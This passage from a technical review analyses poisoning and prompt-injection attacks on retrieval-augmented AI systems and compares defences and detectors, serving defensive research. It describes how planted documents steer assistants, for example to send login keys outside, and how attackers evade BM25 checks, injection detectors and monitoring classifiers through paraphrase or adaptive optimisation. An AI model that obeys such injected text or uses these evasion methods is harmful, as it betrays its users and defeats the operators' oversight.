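| Forum, tuned to the dense model | Dense only | 38% | 48% | 6% |
| Forum, tuned to the dense model | Hybrid, all three values of α | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forum sample, aimed at both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Forum sample, aimed at both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| Forum sample, aimed at both scores | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
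| Wikipedia sample | Dense only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia sample | Hybrid, all three values of α | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The three values of α were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Thornton also gives the stealth rate in the first row as 62%, without explaining the difference.

Against attackers who ignored BM25, the fall from 38% to zero is striking for such a simple change, but it does not prove immunity. If the true rate were 6%, a run of 50 attacks would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The measure also counts an attack as successful only if both documents are retrieved. Under dense retrieval, at least one of the pair reached the top five in 72% of attacks. Thornton doesn't report this figure for the hybrid, so the payload document might still have got through alone. In a separate test with both documents in the prompt, between 47% and 93% of attacks succeeded, depending on the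 language model. None succeeded with only the harmless-looking document in the prompt. Thornton did not test the payload document alone, so it is unknown whether the attack would work without the harmless-looking one.

Attacks aimed at both the sparse and dense scores did better against the hybrid retriever than the original attacks did against dense retrieval. Their joint retrieval rate was 100%, compared with 38%, and their overall success rate was 20% to 44%, compared with 6%. Thornton says that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks harder, but bases this on comparing the new attacks' overall success rate with the original attacks' joint retrieval rate. The new attacks were tested on a smaller collection, with about 3% as many competing documents, which may explain part of their advantage. A fair comparison would run them on both retrievers with the full collection.

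Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, which gives BM25 at least half the weight. All three α settings stopped the original attacks, so those results are no reason to prefer a low α. Attackers who targeted both scores did best when BM25 had the most weight. Thornton did not measure how the mixture affected ordinary retrieval quality.

Thornton tried a simpler adaptation, adding keywords to the planted documents, but none of the 25 configurations achieved joint retrieval. This is hard to reconcile with Sung and colleagues' results, in which documents containing the query were almost always retrieved. The results may differ partly because some of Thornton's configurations used words unrelated to the query, and because success again required retrieving both documents.

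### Always retrieved, yet counted as a failure

Thornton reports 0% attack success for every retriever on Wikipedia, although the planted pair of documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25. The attacks counted as failures only because the documents also appeared for an average of 92% to 100% of the harmless queries, above the 30% limit. An earlier trial on the full set of 96,561 articles had the same outcome in all nine attacks.

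Thornton's explanation is that words about security are rare in an encyclopedia, so a planted document that uses them is retrieved for any query that touches on the subject. BM25 would not keep that document out of the results, because it gives rare words extra weight and few genuine articles contain them. But the forum has thousands of genuine posts about authentication and data theft that compete with the planted pair. Hybrid retrieval may therefore protect a topic only when the collection already covers it well.

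Stealth matters to an attacker who wants a document to go unnoticed for months, but a payload that enters the prompt for nearly every query is worse for an operator than one that appears for a single question. An email like EchoLeak's, written to match many different questions, could fail Thornton's stealth test because it is retrieved for so many of them.

Thornton also tried to catch planted documents from the retrieval log, using a measure called the query pattern differential:

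QPD(d) = sensitive(d) / (sensitive(d) + benign(d))

Here sensitive(d) and benign(d) are how often sensitive and harmless queries retrieve document d. A document retrieved nine times for sensitive queries and once for a harmless one scores 0.9. The method needs no readable features, but someone has to decide in advance which queries are sensitive.

This detector was the best of the four that Thornton evaluated. Its F1 score was 0.63 on Wikipedia and 0.17 on the forum. F1 combines the share of planted documents found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector found 67% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the forum, with fewer than ten alerts a day. An attacker could lower a document's score by making it match harmless queries, but more people would then see the document.

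The last experiment used 156,777 pages of documentation from a network security company and only three attack scenarios. Documents tuned for other collections never appeared in the search results, while documents tuned to the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The documents that failed had been tuned to a different embedding model as well as a different collection, so the experiment cannot show which difference kept them out. The experiment also included no hybrid retriever, so it offers no evidence that BM25 would have helped the company.

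### Expansion terms and max pooling under attack

None of these experiments included a SPLADE-type or SAE-based retriever, and Li and colleagues leave neural sparse systems to future work. SPLADE may not share BM25's resistance to tuned text, even though both use an inverted index. BM25 counts words, but SPLADE's weights come from a neural network, and an attacker could search for text that makes the network produce the desired terms.

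Expansion could make attacks harder or easier. It lets a legitimate page that says "sign in" match a question about "login", so a planted page would face more competition than under BM25, which matches only exact words. But expansion could also let a planted page match "login" without containing it. Mackenzie and colleagues documented that SPLADE-v2 adds commas and stopwords to queries, so a planted document with entries for those tokens might match many unrelated questions. SPLADE-doc would avoid this last problem because it doesn't expand queries.

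Max pooling removes the reward for repetition, but it may also reduce the penalty for adding a payload. If a query word occurs three times in a passage of average length, BM25's term-frequency factor for that word is 0.71. If the attacker appends a payload that doubles the passage's length, the factor falls to 0.59, a loss of 18%. SPLADE takes each term's maximum weight and doesn't adjust for length, so the payload doesn't lower the passage's score unless it changes the weights the network computes from the original text.

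*Adapting Learned Sparse Retrieval for Long Documents* (2023) points out that SPLADE also ignores the positions of terms when it scores a document. Query words scattered around a payload could therefore score as high as a coherent sentence if the network gave them similar weights. SPLADE also ranks by a plain dot product, which Li and colleagues connect with Contriever's weakness. Its logarithm reduces each weight, but the score doesn't penalise a document for having large weights on many terms.

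SAE-based retrievers may be vulnerable to attacks on the dense retrievers they build on. CL-SR, for example, computes its features from the vector that the dense retriever SimLM produces. If a trigger text moves a planted document's SimLM vector close to the query's, the SAE is likely to activate many of the same features for both. The document would then match on features with sensible names, and their contributions would sum exactly to its score. The SAE might instead discard whatever made the trigger effective, particularly if that lay in the part of the vector it cannot reconstruct. Running existing attacks on both SimLM and CL-SR would show which happens.

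A hybrid of dense and SPLADE scores needs its own test for the same reason. BM25 helped on the forum because text tuned to the dense model did not get a higher BM25 score. SPLADE and the dense model are both neural networks, and if they are trained on similar data, they may share weaknesses that BM25 lacks.

### SAE features in attacked chat models

The closest evidence on whether sparse features resist attack comes from chat models. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into six language models, so that the later layers received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. They then attacked the models with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful answers it would normally refuse. The attackers had full access and could optimise against the SAE too.

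The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% with one attack method and from 19.35% to 9.7% with another. Sparser SAEs gave more protection against jailbreaks prepared on the unmodified model. On one version of Google's Gemma, these jailbreaks succeeded 0.9% of the time when an average of 11 features were active and 21.2% when 310 were. Saiyed and colleagues think the SAE acts as a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions to search.

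The benefit was less clear for ready-made jailbreak prompts. The mean success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automated grader and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, but it did not change meaningfully according to a third, which checks for phrases of refusal. When Saiyed and colleagues placed the SAE early in Gemma, the model complied more often with harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached.

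None of this transfers directly to retrieval. A jailbreak has to steer a model through many further layers to a forbidden answer, while a planted document only has to resemble a query. The protection also came from passing the reconstruction to later layers, but SAE-based retrievers rank documents by the features themselves and don't use a reconstruction.

Auditors who rely on SAE features face two further risks. First, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to a text can manipulate which SAE features activate while barely altering the language model's own activations. Second, an SAE from an outside supplier may be compromised. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that inserting a tampered SAE into an otherwise untouched language model can change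 the model's behaviour.

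## Detection experiments: whether sparse features expose planted documents

A retriever's features record what a text is about, and a well-written false document is about the same thing as a true one. The Magic Flute passage with the altered date matches a question about the premiere through the same terms as an accurate passage. An auditor therefore needs information beyond those terms to catch the planted passage.

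### Trigger text, instructions and falsehoods

An auditor might find unnatural trigger text, injected instructions, or plausible falsehoods in a planted document. Trigger text is odd as language and often means nothing to a reader. An instruction to an AI assistant, such as an order to send login keys to an outside address, is odd in a reference document. A plausible falsehood may contain nothing odd, so detecting it takes knowledge from outside the document.

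Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, measured how much the type of attack matters. Their detector uses no sparse features. It checks each retrieved document for phrases that try to override earlier instructions, for strange formatting, for contradictions within the document or with its neighbours, and for a dense vector far from the others. It also checks whether the documents support the model's answer. Giri and colleagues altered documents in four ways and ran 100 samples for each, about 15 of them poisoned:

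| Alteration | Share detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 80–100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 30–75% |
| False qualifier or hedge | 20% | 7–45% |
| Swapped name or number | 0% | 0–20% |

The last row is the Magic Flute case. The samples are small, and the test counted a miss even when the retriever had not returned the altered document, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher. Still, Giri and colleagues expected the swaps to go undetected, because changing a value in place leaves none of the traces that their detector is designed to find.

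The perfect score for instructions also calls for some caution, because the detector has rules for the kind of phrase that the simulated attacks contained. A real attacker can avoid such phrases, for example by writing the payload as a note to a colleague, as in EchoLeak. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CleanBase* that general detectors of injected prompts became much less effective when attackers paraphrased the instructions or left them out.

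### Document terms that no query uses

Learned sparse retrieval suggests a signal of its own. In the password example, the payload gave the planted page an entry for "transfer" that added nothing to its score. An auditor could search for such entries with a retrieval log. Let M(d) be the set of terms through which document d has matched at least one query. The unmatched share of its weight is then

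U(d) = (sum of wⱼ(d) over terms not in M(d)) / (sum of wⱼ(d) over all terms)

The planted page's weights add up to 6.4, and "transfer" accounts for 1.4 of that, so U is 22%. For the honest help page, U is 0. This signal is a proposal based on how the index works, not an experimental result, and real vectors are much messier than these examples.

SPARSEUP-v2 averages 180 active terms per passage. A query with 20 terms can match at most 20 of them, which leaves at least 160 unmatched in an average passage, even if the page is legitimate. The unmatched share falls as a page is retrieved for more kinds of query, so a high value may only mean that the page is new.

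Comparing a page with others that the retriever returns for the same queries would be more informative. If 30 of 40 pages about passwords have an unmatched entry for "account", the entry is normal for the subject, but if only one has an entry for "transfer", an auditor has a reason to open that page. The comparison might also expose some falsehoods. If the vocabulary has a token for each year and ten passages on The Magic Flute have an entry for "1791", a passage with "1789" would stand out, although neither year affects the score. But that passage could be mentioning another event, and if the collection had only one passage on the premiere, there would be nothing to compare it with.

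An attacker could choose a payload that fits the subject. For example, "To reset your password, first enter your old one at this address" contains hardly any terms that would be unusual on a help page. Legitimate pages would cause false alarms because SPLADE adds irrelevant names to texts, and an entry for "edmund" is both rare and unmatched. Sparsity limits would also remove some payload terms from the vector.

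If an SAE had learned a feature for orders addressed to an AI assistant, that feature's activation would be much stronger evidence of a planted document than the word "transfer". For a retriever that stores a single vector per text, the payload would also have to be prominent enough in the chunk to activate the feature.

### Disagreement between word matching and dense similarity

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect text tuned to a dense model, which may share few words with the query, and documents stuffed with the user's question, which share suspiciously many. After a dense retriever returns five documents, ShieldRAG calculates a BM25 score for each and discards any that score below −1.5 or above 2.0. The language model then answers the question from each remaining document separately, and the system searches again for evidence about each candidate answer. The final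 answer draws on this evidence and on information from the model's training.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on Natural Questions with five planted documents per question, drawn from three published attacks. The attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the BM25 check and 12% without it. Other parts of the system mattered more; the success rate rose to 22% when the system generated one candidate answer instead of several. Even with the check, at least one planted document reached the second round of evidence for 58% of questions, compared with 62% without it.

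The lower threshold also seems to work differently from how Wei and colleagues describe it. They say it removes documents with too little word overlap. But by their formula, a document with none of the query's words scores 0, which is above −1.5, so the check keeps it. A score can fall below 0 only if some words have negative weights. A common version of BM25 gives negative weights to words that occur in more than half of the documents:

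weight = log[(N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)]

ShieldRAG calculates these weights from only the five retrieved documents, so N is 5. If it uses this version with natural logarithms, a word in all five documents has a weight of −2.4 and a word in only one has a weight of 1.1. Five planted documents that all repeat the question would therefore score far below the lower threshold. In that case, the check would detect repetition among the retrieved documents rather than a disagreement between word matching and dense similarity.

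The upper threshold could remove good documents by the same arithmetic. If a legitimate page of average length is the only one of the five to contain two of the query's words, once each, it scores 2.2 and the system discards it. The reported answer accuracy might not reveal this mistake. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models in the study, answered 81% of the Natural Questions correctly with no retrieval, so it could often answer correctly without a page that the check had removed, but it would not know the contents of a company's internal memos.

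Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knew the retriever and both thresholds. A language model rewrote the planted documents, received the new BM25 score after each attempt, and tried to bring every document inside the permitted range without weakening its support for the false answer. The results are for 100 questions from HotpotQA, with five planted documents for each:

| Rewrites per question | Planted documents that passed the first check | Attack success rate |
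|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 27% |

Ten rewrites, about two per document, more than doubled the number of documents that got through. The attack success rate rose less because the later stages still blocked some of them. An auditor who relied on the BM25 check alone would have only the middle column. Thornton's attacks on hybrid retrieval also improved once they targeted both scores.

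All three retrievers in these experiments were dense. An operator could replace BM25 with a SPLADE score and show the auditor which terms produced the disagreement. This remains a proposal, and SPLADE may share some of the dense model's weaknesses.

Legitimate documents can also cause disagreement. A check that treats low word overlap as suspicious might flag many of the relevant passages that BM25 missed when Park and colleagues tested differently worded queries.

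### Improbable words in the places that matter

Optimised triggers often read strangely, and a language model can measure how strangely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, do this only for the tokens that most affect the retrieval score. GMTP, which stands for gradient-based masked token probability, works as follows:

1. For each token in a retrieved document, calculate how sharply the similarity score would change if the token's vector changed slightly.
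2. Keep the tokens with above-average sensitivity, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide each of these tokens in turn and use BERT to estimate its probability from the surrounding text.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities, and remove the document if the result is below a threshold.

The threshold is one tenth of the average result for documents relevant to 1,000 queries. On Natural Questions, relevant documents averaged about 29%, which would put the threshold near 3%. Documents planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that combines trigger text with a false answer, averaged 0.02%.

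Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a whole text is to a language model. The table gives the share of retrieved planted documents that each method removed, across three collections searched with DPR:

| Attack | GMTP | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99.9–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Phantom | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding | 100% | 21–62% |

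Phantom's documents target queries that contain a chosen word, here "iPhone". AdvDecoding does the same but uses a language model to choose trigger words that read more naturally, so many of its documents pass the perplexity filter. GMTP still detects them, probably because even natural-looking triggers contain a few improbable words in the places that raise the score.

GMTP also removes some legitimate documents. In the Phantom and AdvDecoding tests, it lowered nDCG@10 on clean collections from 0.418 to 0.389 for Natural Questions and by a third, from 0.171 to 0.114, for MS MARCO. In the PoisonedRAG tests, it raised the score on two clean collections but again lowered it on MS MARCO. Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important tokens. Part numbers and error codes in a company's manuals would be examples, although calibrating the threshold on those manuals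 should help.

BERT estimates the probabilities with its masked-language-model head, which SPLADE also uses to produce terms. But an operator couldn't simply reuse SPLADE's term weights, because SPLADE processes the text without hiding any tokens and retrieval training has changed its head. The operator would need an unmodified copy of BERT and up to ten extra calculations per document.

SPLADE could make it easier to choose which tokens to check. Instead of calculating sensitivities, the system could test the positions whose values max pooling used in the score, though this might miss trigger words elsewhere in the text. Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on DPR, Contriever and ColBERT, a multi-vector retriever on which it removed 96% to 100% of the planted documents. None of these is a SPLADE-type retriever, so the SPLADE version is only a proposal.

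GMTP looks for unnatural trigger text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss naturally written false documents, and they did not test it on any. A document that opens with the user's exact question would probably pass too, since a question contains ordinary words in an ordinary order. An attacker who knew about GMTP could also include its probabilities in the optimisation to find a trigger that is both effective and easy to predict.

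### SAE features in a monitoring model

To find injected instructions, researchers have used SAE features from a language model that processes the text after retrieval. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how long such features keep a trace of an instruction. An ordinary SAE processes each token's vector separately, so a feature may be active at the injected text and inactive a few words later. A persistent SAE gives every feature a running state:

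hⱼ(t) = λⱼ · hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of feature j at token t. Each feature has its own learned λⱼ, which controls how slowly the state fades. If the feature doesn't activate again, a λⱼ of 0.999 preserves 70% of the state after 350 tokens, while a λⱼ of 0.99 preserves 3%.

Luo and colleagues used runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while handling untrusted messages and web pages. Llama-3.3-70B produced the runs. The features came from a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which processed a recording of each run as an outside monitor. The attack had failed in every attacked run, so the agent's own behaviour could not reveal the injection.

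Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary SAE features and the fast-fading features of the persistent SAE gave the strongest signal at the end of the text. Classifiers using these features then fell towards chance accuracy, while the slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's internal vector along directions built from the slow features also made it more likely to answer that an injection had occurred.

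Persistence is useful for watching an agent during a long task, but someone screening stored documents can examine the features at the suspicious text itself, where ordinary SAEs did well. The slow features best preserved the warning but were harder for an auditor to interpret. For Gemma, their automated description scores averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fast features.

The monitor in this experiment processed text that the agent had already fetched, so its features did not affect the ranking and cannot show why the text was retrieved. A retriever's features might not contain the same signal. A language model has to distinguish an instruction from a description to continue a text well, but a retriever often doesn't have to if both match the same queries.

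### Finding poisoned training documents

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, compared sparse features with dense vectors on the related task of finding the training documents that taught a model a planted association. They built a language model that must pass information through a sparse code in every layer, so its features are part of its own calculations. They then trained it further on text that led it to follow the word "deploy" with "confidential".

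The search collection contained 100 poisoned documents and 12,800 clean ones. Each query was an ordinary document with "deploy" inserted, and the system ranked the collection by similarity to it. Mack and colleagues ran the search with raw activations (the model's dense internal vectors), with features from SAEs trained after the model, and with the model's own sparse features.

All three found more poisoned documents with "deploy" in the query than without it, but precision was low. The model's own features did about as well as the SAE features, and especially well in some later layers. Mack and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.078%, but the rate calculated from their counts is 0.78%, so a list of 100 documents would contain 0.78 poisoned ones on average by chance.

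The SAEs were trained on data that included known poisoned examples, which an auditor might not have. The query also contained the trigger word, so an investigator would need to know the trigger, or have an example of it, before starting. The comparison did not include a plain word search, which might have done well because the planted association consists of two ordinary words.

Mack and colleagues used retrieval to search for the source of a model's behaviour after poisoned documents had changed the model during training. They did not examine why a retriever ranked a document highly, which matters in RAG because a planted document can do damage there without changing the model.

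A direct test would plant all three kinds of attack in a collection and train the same simple classifier on dense vectors, SPLADE terms and SAE features from comparable retrievers. It should also include a classifier that uses only the text, since an auditor can always open the document. Systems such as CL-SR calculate their features from a stored dense vector, so the features can't contain information that the vector lacks. They could still make it easier to train the classifier on a few examples, or to explain its warnings. The test would also need an adaptive attacker, because small edits can change which SAE features activate in a language model.

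### Detectors that need no sparse features

Other detectors look for the effects of planted documents on the answering model, or for similarities among the documents. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that the answer gives to each retrieved document and divides it by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares pₖ that sum to 1 and calculates their entropy:

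H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

If five documents receive equal shares of attention, the entropy H is 1.61. If one receives 60% and the others 10% each, H falls to 1.23. Ren and colleagues found that attention tends to concentrate on planted documents, and trained a classifier on entropy and related measures.

The D-SCAN experiments used sets of five documents. Half of the sets were clean, and the others each contained two documents planted using PoisonedRAG. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. D-SCAN scored 0.83 to 0.93 with ten sampled answers per question and 0.80 to 0.88 with only one. It could detect attacks even when they failed. But the test questions all required facts from several documents. When one good page can answer a question, attention might concentrate on that page without any attack.

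*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for words with a strong influence on the model in several retrieved documents at once. TRACE first finds the tokens that most affect the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps phrases that recur across documents, then checks whether the same tokens in several documents strongly influence the prediction of those phrases. With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean retrievals. In 81% of the attacked cases, it also found at least part of the attacker's chosen answer, which would give an investigator a useful lead.

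But honest sources often agree with each other. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean cases in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, and TRACE's false positive rate rose to 39%. They acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish a true consensus from a malicious one.

CleanBase checks the collection before anyone asks a question. Jin and colleagues link each document to its nearest neighbours by dense similarity and keep only the unusually strong links. The cutoff is μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the similarities and z controls how strict the test is. CleanBase then flags every group of at least three documents that are all linked to each other. In a test with PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 6%.

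An attacker can evade CleanBase by planting fewer documents or making them less alike. Jin and colleagues found that this also made the attacks less successful, but that may not hold for every attack. Chang and colleagues usually needed only one planted document per question, and EchoLeak used one email. Neither attack would produce a group of three similar documents about the same question, unless the operator's chunking created one. Chen and colleagues also exclude isolated planted documents from TRACE's scope.

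Sparse features could help an auditor review what these detectors flag. For a group of similar documents, a list of shared terms could show whether they are versions of the same travel policy or five pages that make the same strange claim about a supplier. The detectors would still rely on dense similarities to flag the group.

### Ten planted documents among 100,000

Half of the cases in D-SCAN's test were attacks, but planted documents in a real collection are likely to be rare. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 10 planted ones, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the honest documents:

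| | Documents | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | about 1,009 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. At five minutes per alert, an auditor would need 84 hours to review them all. Catching all ten planted documents would add only one true alert, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about TRACE and recommend it for initial screening rather than automatic blocking of documents.

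An auditor can improve these odds by starting with the documents in the retrieval log, since a planted document affects an answer only if the retriever returns it. Suppose 2,000 of the documents reached a prompt last month, including all ten planted ones. The same detector would then produce 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so nearly a third of the alerts would be true. This approach would miss planted documents whose target question nobody had asked yet.

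Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If both had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, they would jointly flag about 8 planted documents and 10 honest ones in the full collection. Real detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Both could flag an honest page full of product codes, because it could contain improbable tokens and terms that are rare among its neighbours, and a plausible falsehood could pass both checks.

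Readable features might save auditors time even if they don't improve detection. If a list of matched and unmatched terms cut each review from five minutes to one, reviewing 1,009 alerts would take 17 hours instead of 84. But faster reviews could lead auditors to clear planted documents whose terms looked normal.
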